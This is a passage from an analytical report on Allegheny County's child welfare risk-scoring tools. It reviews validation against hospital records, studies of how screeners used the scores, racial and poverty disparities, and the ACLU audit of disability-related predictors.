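The developers checked V2 against hospital records, as they had V1. Most children in the county use the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, whatever their parents' income, so its records avoid the main weakness of the county's files.

The developers compared children on referrals that met the high-risk definition with all other referred children and calculated odds ratios for later hospital visits. An odds ratio of 1 means that the odds of a visit were the same in both groups. For rare events, a ratio of 1.5 means that children in the high-risk group were roughly one and a half times as likely to have a visit.

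| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide-related | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

A 2020 study by the tool's developers found much larger differences. According to Child Welfare Monitor, it covered 47,305 children referred between 2010 and 2016. Of the children in the top 5 percent of risk, 14.5 percent had a hospital visit for an injury, compared with 4.9 percent of those in the bottom half. For injuries from abuse, the figures were 2.0 and 0.2 percent, and suicide attempts and self-harm were also about ten times as common in the top group. The differences are larger than in the 2019 results partly because the 2020 study compared the top 5 percent with the bottom half and left out the children in between. The 2019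 table compares roughly the top quarter with everyone else, which is closer to the decision made under the protocol.

As with V1, placement seems to be related to harm, but only loosely, since 98 percent of the children in the highest-risk group had no hospital visit for abuse.

The check still provides little evidence about bias against poor families. If poor children are injured more often than others, a score that only identified poor families would also predict injuries. Neither the 2019 report nor Child Welfare Monitor's account of the 2020 study compares children who are equally poor.

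The weaker results for Black children are concerning because they appear in every row about injury or self-harm. A high-risk referral raised the odds of an abusive injury by 60 percent for non-Black children but by only 23 percent for Black children. One possible explanation is that Black families have longer files for reasons unrelated to danger, which would make a high score less informative about them.

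The hospital's abuse codes may also play a part, because they depend on a doctor's judgment of whether an injury looks like abuse. HealthDay's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* (2024) describes a study by Salimi-Jazi and colleagues of children admitted to hospital with injuries. Black patients had 75 percent higher odds than White patients of receiving a code for suspected abuse, as MDedge also reported, and race remained a risk factor after the researchers adjusted for other differences. If doctors wrongly suspect abuse in some Black children with low scores, the link between scores and abuse codes will look weaker than it is. But the link is also weaker for injuries of any kind, which don't require a judgment about cause, so doctors' suspicions cannot be the whole explanation.

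The developers included cancer as a placebo test, since nothing about a family's child welfare history should predict it. For all children together, the ratio was 1.23, which could easily be due to chance, so the test worked. The 2020 study found no link with cancer either. For non-Black children in the 2019 report, however, the ratio was 1.68 (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), which was higher than the ratio for abusive injuries and less plausibly due to chance. Cancer is rare and there were several comparisons, so one odd result is not alarming. But the result might also mean that high-scoring families are more likely to use this hospital, in which case the injury ratios for non-Black children are somewhat too high as well.

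### Hello Baby and the rule about universal data

In September 2020 the county launched Hello Baby, a programme for newborns whose model follows a stricter rule about data. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) describes how the programme sorts families into three tiers. Every family can use a website and a support line. A neighbourhood family centre contacts families with moderate needs. The 5 percent with the highest scores are offered help from a social worker and a family engagement specialist, which can include nappies, housing assistance or drug treatment.

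The model predicts whether the county will remove a child from home by the age of three. The developers built it using records of 52,520 children born from 2012 to 2015, 1.8 percent of whom were removed. They considered only data from "universal" systems, which in principle record everyone who experiences a given event. Jail records qualified because there is no separate private system for better-off parents. The developers excluded mental health records, which the county has only for people whose treatment Medicaid paid for, because they were concerned that such partial records might bias the results. They also left out race, which added no predictive power.

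With this design rule, the people who built the AFST adopted Eubanks's argument about families who pay privately. V2 does not follow the rule, because its three behavioural health variables come from the same partial records. According to the blog, the AFST still used behavioural health data in 2023. The county was therefore more careful about uneven records in a programme that offers voluntary help than in a tool that can lead to an investigation.

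Even the stricter rule leaves many signs of poverty in the model. Its 59 features include whether private insurance paid for the birth, whether the mother received food from WIC (a nutrition programme for mothers and young children on low incomes), and whether she had lived in public housing or a homeless shelter. The birth certificate form includes questions about insurance and WIC for every mother, so both are recorded consistently. But they can still indicate low income, and consistent recording does not correct for placements that happen more readily in poor families.

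The figures in the 2020 report show how strongly the tiers still follow income.

| Tier | Children | Share born on Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 2,626 | 88% |
| Family Support | 13,130 | 67% |
| Universal | 36,764 | 9% |
| All births | 52,520 | 28% |

Children born on Medicaid also account for most removals, about three-quarters judging by the relative risks in the report, though that estimate is rough enough to be compatible with 88 percent. An accurate model of removals would therefore produce a top group made up mostly of poor families, but the same pattern would appear if officials removed poor children too readily.

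The rule also makes the model rely on less direct signs of risk, such as court cases and nights in a shelter. In *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, a review of the plans for the programme under its earlier name, Veale (2019) stressed that poverty is not a direct cause of abuse and pointed to other factors, including a mother's untreated depression and a caregiver's substance abuse. Treatment records might reveal these factors. The developers tested versions with the health records, but their 2020 report does not give the difference in accuracy.

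The final model was still accurate, with an AUC of 0.92 in the 2020 report and 0.93 in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025). Its task is easier than the AFST's, so the high AUC doesn't show that it is a better model. Most newborns' families show no sign of trouble, whereas the AFST has to distinguish between families that someone has already reported. Four out of five children in the Priority tier were not removed by age three. Even with a perfect model, only 36 percent of the tier would have been removed, because the tier contains 5 percent of all children and only 1.8 percent of all children were removed.

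A mistake also does less damage here than at the hotline, because an unnecessary offer of help is easier to refuse than an investigation. Parents can opt out of being scored within 20 days after the county sends them a postcard, and they can still ask for services if they do. Veale had urged the county to promise that it would use the scores only for voluntary help, and the county says that child welfare staff will never see them. Veale also recommended deleting scores once they have served their purpose, but the county keeps them permanently for research. Deleting them would have been only a partial safeguard because, as Veale notes, anyone with the model and the family's records could recalculate the score.

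Hello Baby also provides a test of how much poverty alone can predict. The developers compared the Priority tier with a similar number of families chosen at random from those on Medicaid. Children in the Priority tier were 22 times as likely to be removed from their homes as other children, while those in the Medicaid group were only 3 times as likely. For deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment, the ratios were 5.5 and 2.8, and the difference could be due to chance because there were only 93 such cases. The model was therefore clearly better than a simple poverty rule at predicting removal, the proxy outcome that the developers trained it on, but it is uncertain whether it was better at predicting the most direct measure of harm in the county's records.

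## 2016 to 2026: what the scores did to screening decisions

A biased score harms a family only if it changes someone's decision. Allegheny County's hotline staff can override the AFST, and they were choosing which families to investigate long before it existed. The tool's effect is the difference between the decisions they make with the score and those they would have made without it. Some researchers have estimated this difference by comparing the years before and after the launch. In Colorado, two counties randomly chose which cases staff would discuss with a score. Another group of researchers compared staff decisions with what would have happened if staff had always followed the score.

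### Before and after the launch

The county commissioned the first evaluation from Stanford University. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children referred before the launch, mostly from January 2015 to July 2016, with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018, when V1 was in use. All were in General Protective Services (GPS) referrals, which staff may screen out.

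Their main method was interrupted time series analysis, which fits a trend to the months before a change and checks whether later months depart from it. In its usual form,

outcome = a + b × (month) + c × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + d × (months since the launch).

Here c is the sudden jump at the launch and d is the change in the trend afterwards.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. The accuracy of these decisions rose after the launch, but part of the gain then faded, and faster for Black children than for White children. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate, meaning that more of the screened-out children were referred again within 60 days. The share of children whom staff screened in had been falling before the launch but then stopped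 falling, and this effect was larger for Black children.

These results depend partly on re-referrals, which the county later dropped as a proxy outcome. At about the same time, the county also changed its rule that staff must visit a home before closing a report about a household with a child under seven, lowering the age limit to four. Most of the decline in accuracy for screened-out children was among those aged four to six, so the rule change may explain the decline better than the AFST does.

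For a second phase, completed in 2023, the Stanford team compared the same early period with October 2019 to March 2021. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the chance that staff screened in a GPS referral rose by only 2 percentage points, but there was a larger change in which children they investigated. The team also calculated scores for the earlier referrals and found that low-scoring children had become less likely to be investigated and high-scoring children much more likely. Staff decisions had therefore moved closer to the scores, so any unfairness in the scores could have affected which families were investigated.

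The second phase also used Child Protective Services (CPS) reports as a check, because the county must investigate all of them and the AFST cannot affect that decision. After the launch, the share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20 percent for GPS reports and by 18.4 percent for CPS reports. The county attributes the drop to changes in policy and practice other than the tool.

Removals from home also fell after GPS investigations, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall after CPS investigations was smaller and could easily be chance. This contrast is limited evidence for the tool, because a clear fall in one group and an unclear one in the other do not prove that the two groups differ. There are also far fewer CPS reports, which makes a real fall harder to detect, and the pandemic began about five months into the later period.

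### Black and White families

The most detailed study of Allegheny's decisions, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), concerns race. It examined 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST, still work with the county, and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. These ties, which they disclose in the paper, are a reason to look closely at their choices but not to dismiss the results.

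Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving only White children. Afterwards, the screen-in rate fell by 4.0 points for referrals involving Black children and by 0.7 points for the others. The change in the gap is the difference between the two:

−4.0 − (−0.7) = −3.3 points.

This is a "difference-in-differences" estimate. It assumes that without the AFST the two rates would have moved in parallel.

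Part of the original gap might reflect differences in the families' circumstances. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore compared referrals with the same score, while also allowing for the allegation, the type of caller, the children's ages and similar details. The earlier gap was then 6.4 points, and the AFST cut it by 3.1 points, or about half. (For consistency they used scores from V3, which staff began to see in July 2019, and calculated them retrospectively for earlier referrals.)

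The gap shrank most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where it fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. Most of these referrals come under the high-risk protocol. A year-by-year analysis suggests that the overall gap narrowed sharply in 2016 and then widened again, but that the improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted.

Using CPS reports to account for other changes, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that the racial gap in removals within three months also fell, by 1.7 percentage points, or 48 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval ranging from a reduction of about 3.5 points to almost no change.

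They also asked whether decisions had become better or only more equal. They counted a miss when staff screened out a referral and the county then placed a child from it in foster care within six months. Misses fell from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 referrals for White families and from 30.2 to 27.0 for Black families. Investigations with no placement within six months also became less common overall, but increased among the highest-scoring families. If an investigation that finds no reason for removal still hurts a family, these families bore some of the harm that came with reducing misses.

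Rittenhouse and colleagues think the benefits very probably outweigh this drawback, because a miss can leave a child in serious danger and high-scoring families may gain from services. Their measure has the same weakness as the AFST's proxy outcome. If caseworkers remove some poor children who would have been safe at home, the analysis counts each earlier decision to leave such a family alone as a miss. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that removals can be wrong, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often they are.

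In 2023 the county published a table comparing its Stanford results with earlier drafts of the Rittenhouse study and of a Colorado trial, and found "striking alignment" on racial disparities. The agreement is weaker in detail. In the Stanford evaluation, the racial gap in removals disappeared and the gap in investigations shrank by 32 percent, but the county's table marks neither result as statistically significant. The county called the Rittenhouse study independent despite its authors' links to the tool. That study's 2023 draft reported a 70 percent cut in the removal gap among investigated families, whereas the published figure of 48 percent covers all GPS referrals.

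The table also reports that the Colorado tool cut disparities in hospital visits by a statistically significant 56 percent. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), the paper on that trial, has since reported a software-related error in an earlier significance test. The corrected reductions are still large, but they could be due to chance.

### How screeners used the number

Average effects like these do not show whether staff follow a score blindly, but a fault in V1 made it possible to check. Some of the model's inputs were calculated wrongly at the time of the call, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared staff decisions when the score was correct and when it was wrong. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, decisions moved closer to the scores after the launch, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it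 was wrong.

Screeners did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, and could notice when a score did not fit them. This is good evidence that they did not simply obey the scores, although most of the errors were small. It doesn't show that staff could also spot a bias built into the model. A score inflated by uneven records would match the family's file, because the file is uneven in the same way, whereas a score produced by a fault conflicts with it.

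*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) looked at differences between workers during the same episode. Senior workers were far more likely to investigate than junior ones, even when the score and other details of the case were similar, so a family's chance of an investigation still depended on who handled the call. The paper found no evidence that experience made workers better at compensating for wrong scores.

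The evidence on whether the AFST made screeners more alike is mixed. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among 11 screeners, though so small a group might not reveal one. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated each of 29 screeners' racial gaps and found that they varied less after the launch. However, they included anyone with at least 20 calls in each period. With 10 calls about Black families and 10 about White families, and a screen-in rate of 45 percent, the standard error of the gap is

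√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/10 + 1/10)) ≈ 0.22,

or 22 percentage points. Some of the extreme gaps before the launch may therefore be noise.

In interviews, the county's screeners said that how much they relied on the AFST depended on what they knew about a case that the model did not include, and on their own views of what it could do well. It also depended on pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool, and on their awareness that the model predicted something different from what they were trying to decide.

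*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, *Sociological Science*, January 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' meetings instead of interviews, which rely on what people remember or choose to report. The study covers Douglas County, Colorado, not Allegheny. Soon after introducing a similar tool, the county recorded its teams discussing 207 reports and chose at random which teams could see the scores.

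Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own view and ignored those in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually dismissed it, pointing out that the model relied on old records or didn't take the current report into account. In one neglect case with a score of 19, a caseworker thought the number was too high because the boy was not malnourished and had small pieces of soap to wash with, and the team screened the report out. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall.

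The caseworkers knew little about how the tool worked. Some thought that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. The model did use data on public benefits, but the paper does not compare how teams treated families who received benefits with how they treated families who did not.

Different procedures may explain why these transcripts seem to contradict the Allegheny figures, which show that high-scoring families became much more likely to face an investigation. Douglas County's teams looked at the score only after reaching an initial decision, and they did not have to act on it. In Allegheny, the screener sees the score before making a recommendation, and a supervisor must override the default to close a high-risk referral. Allegheny's rules may therefore have changed decisions more than the score did.

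### A randomised trial in Colorado

The trial by Grimon and Mills covered 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. A computer randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown to staff or hidden from them, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again. Like the AFST, the tool predicted removal within two years on a scale of 1 to 20, but there was no default decision. Vaithianathan and her colleagues developed the tool, and the trial belongs to a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

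Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, which is a major advantage over using placement. They chose six kinds of visit that are associated with maltreatment, put each on a common scale and averaged them. For each kind of visit,

z = (child's number of visits − average in the hidden-score group) / standard deviation in that group,

and the harm index is the average of the six values of z, rescaled so that its own standard deviation is 1. When staff could see the score, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

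| Hospital visits per child | Score hidden | Change when staff saw the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six measures fell, but none of the declines was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures before the trial but had not specified how to combine them. A simple count of separate visits gives a less certain result (p = 0.10). The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the tool protected some children, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

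Seeing a high score did not make staff more likely to investigate. They investigated about 30 percent of children in both groups, but they chose different children. The share of visited children found to have injuries was about 5 percentage points higher, compared with a starting rate of 6 percent. Later harm was lower among children whom staff screened out, which suggests that staff were better at recognising who was safe.

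A possible explanation comes from the teams' notes, which mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool summarised the family's history, leaving the teams more time to think about the new allegation. The score also had more chance to influence the discussion than in Douglas County, because these teams saw it before their main discussion rather than after an initial decision.

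Grimon and Mills also considered whether requiring staff to investigate high-scoring children would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden and only 0.1 above when staff could see it. Staff who could see the score were already finding most of the high-scoring children in danger, so a mandatory rule would probably have achieved little. This is evidence against a default like Allegheny's, though Rittenhouse and colleagues credit that default with much of the improvement in racial equality there.

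Two other studies suggest that results depend on where in the process a score appears. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements among the highest-risk children and reduced later maltreatment reports, with no sign of wider racial gaps. In Allegheny, investigators and judges never see the score, so it cannot influence their decisions in this way.

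Eiermann (2024) compared records from 121 counties in eight states. When counties adopted risk tools for use during investigations, confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by around 1 percent. The drop was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. The decline could mean that fewer children suffered harm or that caseworkers confirmed fewer allegations.

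### Why the findings on race seem to conflict

Cheng and colleagues (2022) appear to reach the opposite conclusion from Rittenhouse and colleagues, who credit the tool with reducing racial disparities. Their title, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, credits the workers instead. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions that Allegheny's staff made while using the AFST with the decisions that would have resulted if staff had always followed the score.

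Both findings can be right because they use different baselines. Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether staff treated Black and White families more equally with the tool than before it, while Cheng and colleagues asked whether staff using the tool treated them more equally than the tool alone would have.

An invented example shows how staff and the tool together can produce more equal investigation rates than either would alone. Suppose that 40 percent of Black families and 30 percent of White families have high scores. The table gives the percentage of each group that the county investigates.

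| | High scores: Black / White | Low scores: Black / White | All Black families | All White families | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 60 / 50 | 40 / 30 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| Staff with the tool | 80 / 80 | 30 / 30 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Tool alone | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Without the tool, staff treat Black and White families with the same score differently. The tool removes that difference, but Black families have high scores more often. If staff follow the scores strictly, the full racial difference in scores becomes a difference in investigations. If they use some discretion, the scores and the racial difference in them affect investigations less.

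Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the AFST to work without people. That is a fair description of what happened to families, but the comparison is still useful to a county that is considering stricter defaults or worries about overworked staff accepting whatever the screen shows.

Grimon and Mills estimated that, without the score, staff in their Colorado county were 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. When staff could see the score, the gap was smaller, and also smaller than it would have been if the county had simply investigated the highest-scoring 30 percent. These estimates are rough because only 170 children in the trial were Black.

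### What the studies say about poor families

The strongest argument for the AFST is that screeners without a tool are biased too. The data support this on race. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that before the tool's launch, staff were roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black family than a White family with the same potential for future maltreatment. Afterwards, the difference was 6 to 7 points. They measured that potential by later placement, so any bias in placements would also affect their estimate, but the Colorado trial also found a large racial gap among children with similar scores.

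Eubanks's main argument was about poverty, which most of these studies do not measure. The second Stanford evaluation adjusted for a child's age, race, sex and risk score, but not for family income. Rittenhouse and colleagues did not adjust for income or benefits either. The closest measure of poverty in their data is the type of allegation. Over the whole period, staff screened in about 57 percent of referrals that alleged a missing or inadequate home, compared with 44 percent of all GPS referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues used allegations only to make the comparison between Black and White families fairer, and did not report whether the AFST changed decisions about housing.

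Race is an unreliable proxy for income here, even though Black families in the county are more likely to be poor. A tool could narrow the racial gap while widening the gap between poor and better-off families, as in this invented set of 200 referrals.

| | Referrals | Investigated before | Investigated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, poor | 80 | 44 | 44 |
| Black, better-off | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| White, poor | 50 | 23 | 30 |
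| White, better-off | 50 | 20 | 15 |

The share of Black families that the county investigates falls from 54 to 50 percent and the share of White families rises from 43 to 45 percent, so the racial gap shrinks from 11 points to 5. But the gap between poor and better-off families grows from 9 points to 27, mainly because the county investigates more poor White families and fewer better-off families of both races. The published results on race fit this pattern and one in which poor families gained equally well, so they do not settle Eubanks's claim about poverty.

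Of the studies described here, only the trial by Grimon and Mills is known to separate families by benefit receipt, using food benefits (SNAP) as a sign of low income. Children with higher scores had more harm in hospital records, both among those on SNAP and among those not on it, so the scores did not simply reflect poverty. The published hospital comparisons for the AFST lacked this check. The check does not show that a given score meant the same amount of harm in both groups.

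When staff could not see the score, children on SNAP suffered more harm than other children. The difference was at most half as large when staff could see it, though this change could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills argue that the data still make it unlikely that the tool widened the difference. The evidence on children's safety therefore leans towards the tool having helped poor families.

The results for investigations are less favorable to the tool. Without the score, staff showed no sign of investigating children on SNAP more often than others, even among children with similar scores. The results therefore don't support the argument that staff in this county were also biased against poor families. Strictly following the scores would have led to investigations of significantly more low-income children than staff investigated on their own. Some of these extra investigations might have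 been justified, since low-income children suffered more harm. But Grimon and Mills estimated that strictly following the scores would not have protected low-income children any better than staff using the tool did, although that estimate depends on assumptions about how much good an investigation does.

This supports part of Eubanks's argument, because a score built from government records directed more attention to poor families than experienced staff thought necessary. It also shows that staff prevented most of that effect. Neither finding transfers easily to Allegheny. The Colorado county is richer than the national average, its staff were free to ignore the score, and most of the model's predictive power came from past child welfare records, whereas V1 had 30 variables for benefit receipt.

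Allegheny's own records could provide a more direct test. Analysts could compare families on benefits with other families before and after August 2016, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did with Black and White families. The switch to V2 at the end of 2018 offers a second comparison. If V1's benefit variables led to more investigations of poor families, the gap in investigation rates between families on benefits and others should have widened when V1 arrived and narrowed when the county dropped those variables. The new default rules and other changes in V2 would complicate the second comparison, but analysts could reduce that problem by looking at referrals outside the defaults in both periods.

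## 2022 to 2026: disability predictors, complaints and the law

By July 2021 Allegheny County had given outsiders the model weights that Eubanks says it refused to give her. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, obtained the weights and a large set of the county's records, and analysed both with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reported the results in June 2023. The audit brought new attention to disability, which overlaps heavily with poverty in the county's files, although US law treats the two very differently.

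### What the auditors tested

The records covered referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, and were nearly the same data the developers had used to build V2. The county also supplied three months of records from early 2021, when staff were using the scores. The auditors mostly tested the model in use in July 2021, a slightly updated V2 that they call V2.1. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that staff began to see V3 scores in July 2019, so the two accounts conflict on the versions or their dates. The auditors had information about V3's weights but no V3 records, so they could not repeat the tests on V3.

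The researchers mostly changed one part of the tool at a time and observed what happened. They compared people who differed in a single variable, retrained the model without certain data, and regrouped the children's scores by household. They measured accuracy by AUC because the developers had done so, but they did not accept it as proof of fairness, because AUC depends on which children the county removes and the tool influences which families the county investigates.

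### A mental health record and up to three points

V2.1 used three variables from behavioural health records, which cover publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. One recorded whether the alleged victim had such a history, and another recorded whether the alleged perpetrator did. The third counted the days since a parent with such a history had last used a service.

The auditors found several people in the files who matched on every variable except the alleged perpetrator's history. The score was 0 to 3 points higher when the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record.

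The difference varies because the score is a position in a ranking. The record adds the same amount to every child's total, but the totals are closer together in some parts of the ranking than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it adds 0.3. If each point of the score covers 0.1 of the total in the middle of the scale and 0.5 near the top, a child in the middle rises by 3 points and a child near the top by 1 point or not at all. A rise of 3 points can take a child from 15 to 18, where the high-risk protocol begins.

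The matches are good evidence of how a mental health record affects the model's score, since the model's other inputs are the same within each match. They do not give the average effect on families, because the auditors found only some exact matches. They also cannot show whether a greater risk to the child justified the higher scores.

V3 may treat disability differently from V2. According to the ACLU, V3 includes diagnoses of particular mental health disorders, as V1 did. V2's developers had planned to restore the treatment fields they dropped, and the ACLU's account suggests that they did.

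### Accuracy that hardly changed

The auditors then retrained the model without particular groups of variables.

| Data removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.739 |
| Juvenile probation | 0.737 |
| "Ever in" variables | 0.737 |
| Behavioural health | Less than 0.01 lower |
| All of these | Less than 0.01 lower |

A change of 0.002 is small. In 1,000 pairs of children, each with one child whom the county later placed and one whom it did not, the full model ranks 739 pairs correctly and the model without juvenile probation data ranks 737.

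At least one person had a juvenile probation record in 27 percent of referrals involving a Black household, compared with 9 percent of others. Removing this data reduced the share of the affected families labelled high-risk by more than 10 percent. The ACLU argues that when two models are about equally accurate, choosing between them is a policy decision, even if developers treat it as a technical one.

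That argument is strong, but deleting these variables may help families less than the accuracy figures suggest. For referrals with five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of other households, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the "ever in" variables, the gap was 15.6 points. Redundant encoding, where other variables carry much of the same information, would explain why the tool keeps its accuracy and most of the racial gap without them.

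### One score for the whole household

The ACLU describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the youngest, who has the lowest score. Because one child scores 18 and at least one is under 16, the high-risk protocol applies to the whole referral.

This rule also affects racial differences. When the auditors looked at children individually, Black and non-Black children received all scores except 1 and 20 at similar rates. When they grouped the children into households and applied the protocol, 33 percent of Black households were classified as high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Family size does not explain this difference, since Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. Following the county's practice, the auditors counted a household as Black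 if the records listed anyone on the referral as Black.

County staff must assess every child on a referral, but the ACLU argues that this duty does not determine which scores the screener should see. The county could show a separate score for each child, or only the score of the child the call is about.

The developers had also measured accuracy mainly for individual children, although staff see one result per household. When the auditors measured it by household, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences. They also compared children across racial groups, for example by measuring how often the model gave a Black child who was later placed in foster care a higher rank than a non-Black child who was not. These comparisons suggested the model performed significantly worse for Black children.

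### How SSI stands for both poverty and disability

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a federal payment for people with very little income and savings who are disabled or at least 65 years old. A working-age parent who receives it is therefore both poor and disabled. V1 used SSI records, but V2 did not.

An invented example shows how the two meanings become mixed. Out of 1,000 families with a referral, 100 receive SSI and have a placement rate of 20 percent. Another 500 are poor but not on SSI, with a rate of 18 percent, and the remaining 400 are better-off, with a rate of 5 percent. The average for everyone not on SSI is

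(500 × 18% + 400 × 5%) / 900 = 12.2%.

The risk for families on SSI is almost 8 points higher than for everyone else but only 2 points higher than for other poor families. If the model has no other information about income, its weight for SSI reflects the full difference of almost 8 points. Disabled parents then receive higher scores mainly because they are poor, while other poor parents with nearly the same risk do not.

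The county gave the Associated Press (AP) a different reason for using SSI. It said that children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect, according to Youth Today's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, a reprint of the AP's March 2023 story. This reason fits V1 poorly, since nearly all of V1's benefit variables describe people other than the child whose risk it estimates.

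### Records that never expire

An "ever in" variable records whether a person has ever appeared in a government system, such as the county jail or juvenile probation. It can change from 0 to 1 but never back. By contrast, V1's measure of time on food benefits over the last three years returns to zero three years after a family stops claiming them. A family's total score can still fall as other facts change, but a parent cannot change the part that comes from an "ever in" variable. A jail record counts regardless of the charge, even without a conviction.

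The ACLU's account suggests that V2.1 also kept an "ever in" variable for Medicaid, which counted people who had enrolled even if they never used the coverage. At least one "ever in" benefit variable applied to 97 percent of Black households and 80 percent of others in the data. A variable that common does little to distinguish one referred family from another, and mainly separates poor families from the minority who have never enrolled in a public programme.

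Families also have little chance to challenge a score, because many do not know the tool exists and the county does not disclose their scores. Cheng and colleagues found that some screeners tried to correct for poverty by sometimes disregarding a high score when they thought a family's economic position was the main reason for it. But screeners do not see the values behind the score, so they have to guess whether poverty is the main reason.

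### The case for using disability data

The ACLU asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published the audit. The county answered some of the AP's questions for a January 2023 story, which WESA carried as *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*. In it, the county defended disability data as "predictive of the outcomes" and added that parents with disabilities may need extra support. The county had sometimes removed such data when it updated the model.

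Putnam-Hornstein gave a stronger defence in a late 2023 ABA Journal article, *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* She said she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerised or on paper, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. Severe untreated depression or addiction can affect a child's safety, and a caseworker who ignored it would be careless.

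But V2.1 did not measure how ill a parent was or how the illness affected the child. Two of its three variables recorded only whether someone had ever used a public service, so a parent who had recovered after treatment and one who was still seriously ill could be recorded the same way. The third, the time since a parent last used a service, was more informative but still ambiguous, since people may stop treatment because they have recovered or because they have given up on it.

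The county's point about support is weaker because a high score leads to an investigation, not an offer of help. Hello Baby does offer voluntary help, but its model leaves out mental health records.

Traci LaLiberte, a child welfare researcher at the University of Minnesota, told the AP that disabled people are overrepresented in the child welfare system but that there is no evidence they harm their children more often. She thinks a tool should consider what parents do, not characteristics they cannot change. The county's point that disability predicts placement does not resolve her objection, because agencies may remove children from disabled parents too readily.

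### The AP investigation and the federal complaints

The AP began reporting on the AFST in April 2022. Its first story, which WHYY carried as *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, questioned the tool's reliability and its effect on racial disparities. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services disputed several points in a reply published on 9 May. Later that month, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also objected to how the story described their work on the tool.

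The reporters obtained lists of variables for several tools and found that the same developers had chosen different predictors in different places. In Los Angeles, the developers left out criminal history and ZIP codes to address concerns about racial bias, but they continued to use both in Allegheny. These differences support the ACLU's view that choosing predictors is partly a policy decision.

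Lawyers in the US Justice Department's civil rights division cited the AP's story in the autumn of 2022 when urging people to file formal complaints about disability discrimination, according to two of the AP's sources. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, filed one that October for Andrew Hackney, a father with an intellectual disability. She also filed or helped with complaints for two other local families, one involving mental health and the other recovery from addiction.

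Frank told the ABA Journal that the department opened a formal investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and no finding, settlement or lawsuit resulting from the complaints has become public. In April 2026, NCCPR (2026) did not know whether the investigation was still open but doubted that it was.

### The Hackney family

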